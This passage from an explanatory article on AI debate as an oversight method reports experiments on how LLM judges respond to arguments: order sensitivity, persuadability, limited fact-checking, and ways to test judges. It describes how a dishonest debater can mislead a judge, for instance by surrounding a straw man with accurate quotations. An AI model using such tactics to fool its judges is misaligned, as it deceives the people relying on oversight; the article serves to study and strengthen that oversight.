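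This isn't necessarily a fault, since judges should respond to better arguments and these cases had no agreed right answer. But it is unclear whether the judges were rewarding quality. They consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 comparisons, so their rankings are a rough measure of quality too.

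A judge with a low persuadability score can be worse than one with a high score. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was among the least persuadable judges, but when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides, it changed its verdict 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from random guessing. It abandoned its original view in 82 per cent of cases when given an argument for one side only. It seems to have been unable to tell the arguments apart and to have had no firm view of its own. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in 11 per cent of the swaps and abandoned its original view in only about one in ten of the one-sided cases.

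A judge's response to an argument also depends on how the argument is presented. With its larger reasoning budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed its view in 11 per cent of cases when it read a one-sided argument without seeing its own earlier answer, and in 55 per cent when the prompt included that answer.

### A few fact-checks can mislead

Giving a judge a way to check claims does not guarantee better verdicts. In a small experiment with questions about three invented continents, the debaters could read a description of the continent but the judge could not. The judge could ask a limited number of yes-or-no questions of another model that had the description. Llama 3.3 70B was the stronger of the two judges.

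| Questions allowed | Dishonest side's wins, 70B judge | Dishonest side's wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With 20 questions the larger judge made no mistakes, but that test covered only 39 debates.

The larger judge's new mistakes came mainly from badly framed questions. In one case it asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description included the payment but nothing about a dispute, yet the answer was no, which made the honest debater appear to be lying. The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side, then trusted that side's whole case. A dishonest debater could encourage this mistake by surrounding a straw man with accurate quotations.

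### Testing a judge beforehand

Whether the critic is more accurate than the judge is the easiest thing to establish in advance. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both on a small set of labelled problems and using debate only where the critic has a clear advantage. The labels need checking first. When the team reviewed BigCodeBench, a widely used programming benchmark, it flagged problems with the wording or the tests in 646 of 1,140 tasks. A critic could win some debates about such tasks by truthfully predicting that a sound program would fail a broken test.

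A small test set will contain too few false charges to show how well the judge handles them. The larger Qwen critic was wrong in about 11 per cent of debates, so 100 labelled problems would yield about 11 cases. If the judge got five of those right, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 72 per cent. Testers should write false charges on purpose, including misquotations and straw men, and mix them with an equal number of fair ones. A judge that always accepts or always rejects charges would then get only half of them right.

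Sensitivity to order is easier to test because the test needs no labels. The tester swaps the order of the two sides' speeches, where the format allows it, and counts how many verdicts change. Replacing a skilled debater with a weaker one on the same side measures how much the result depends on the debater's skill. On questions with known answers, the tester can also check whether the greater skill moved verdicts toward the correct answer.

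It is hard to tell from a judge's written reasons whether it checked a charge, as the grid problem showed. Testers can get better evidence by keeping the charge the same and changing one fact it depends on, such as a line of the program or the word "even" in an opponent's claim. A judge that checks the charge should then change its ruling, while one that only summarises the charge will probably repeat it.

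All these tests measure how a judge handles the particular critics that the testers used. Training can produce attacks that those critics didn't make, so developers would need to repeat the tests with critics from different points in training, using labelled problems kept out of the training set.
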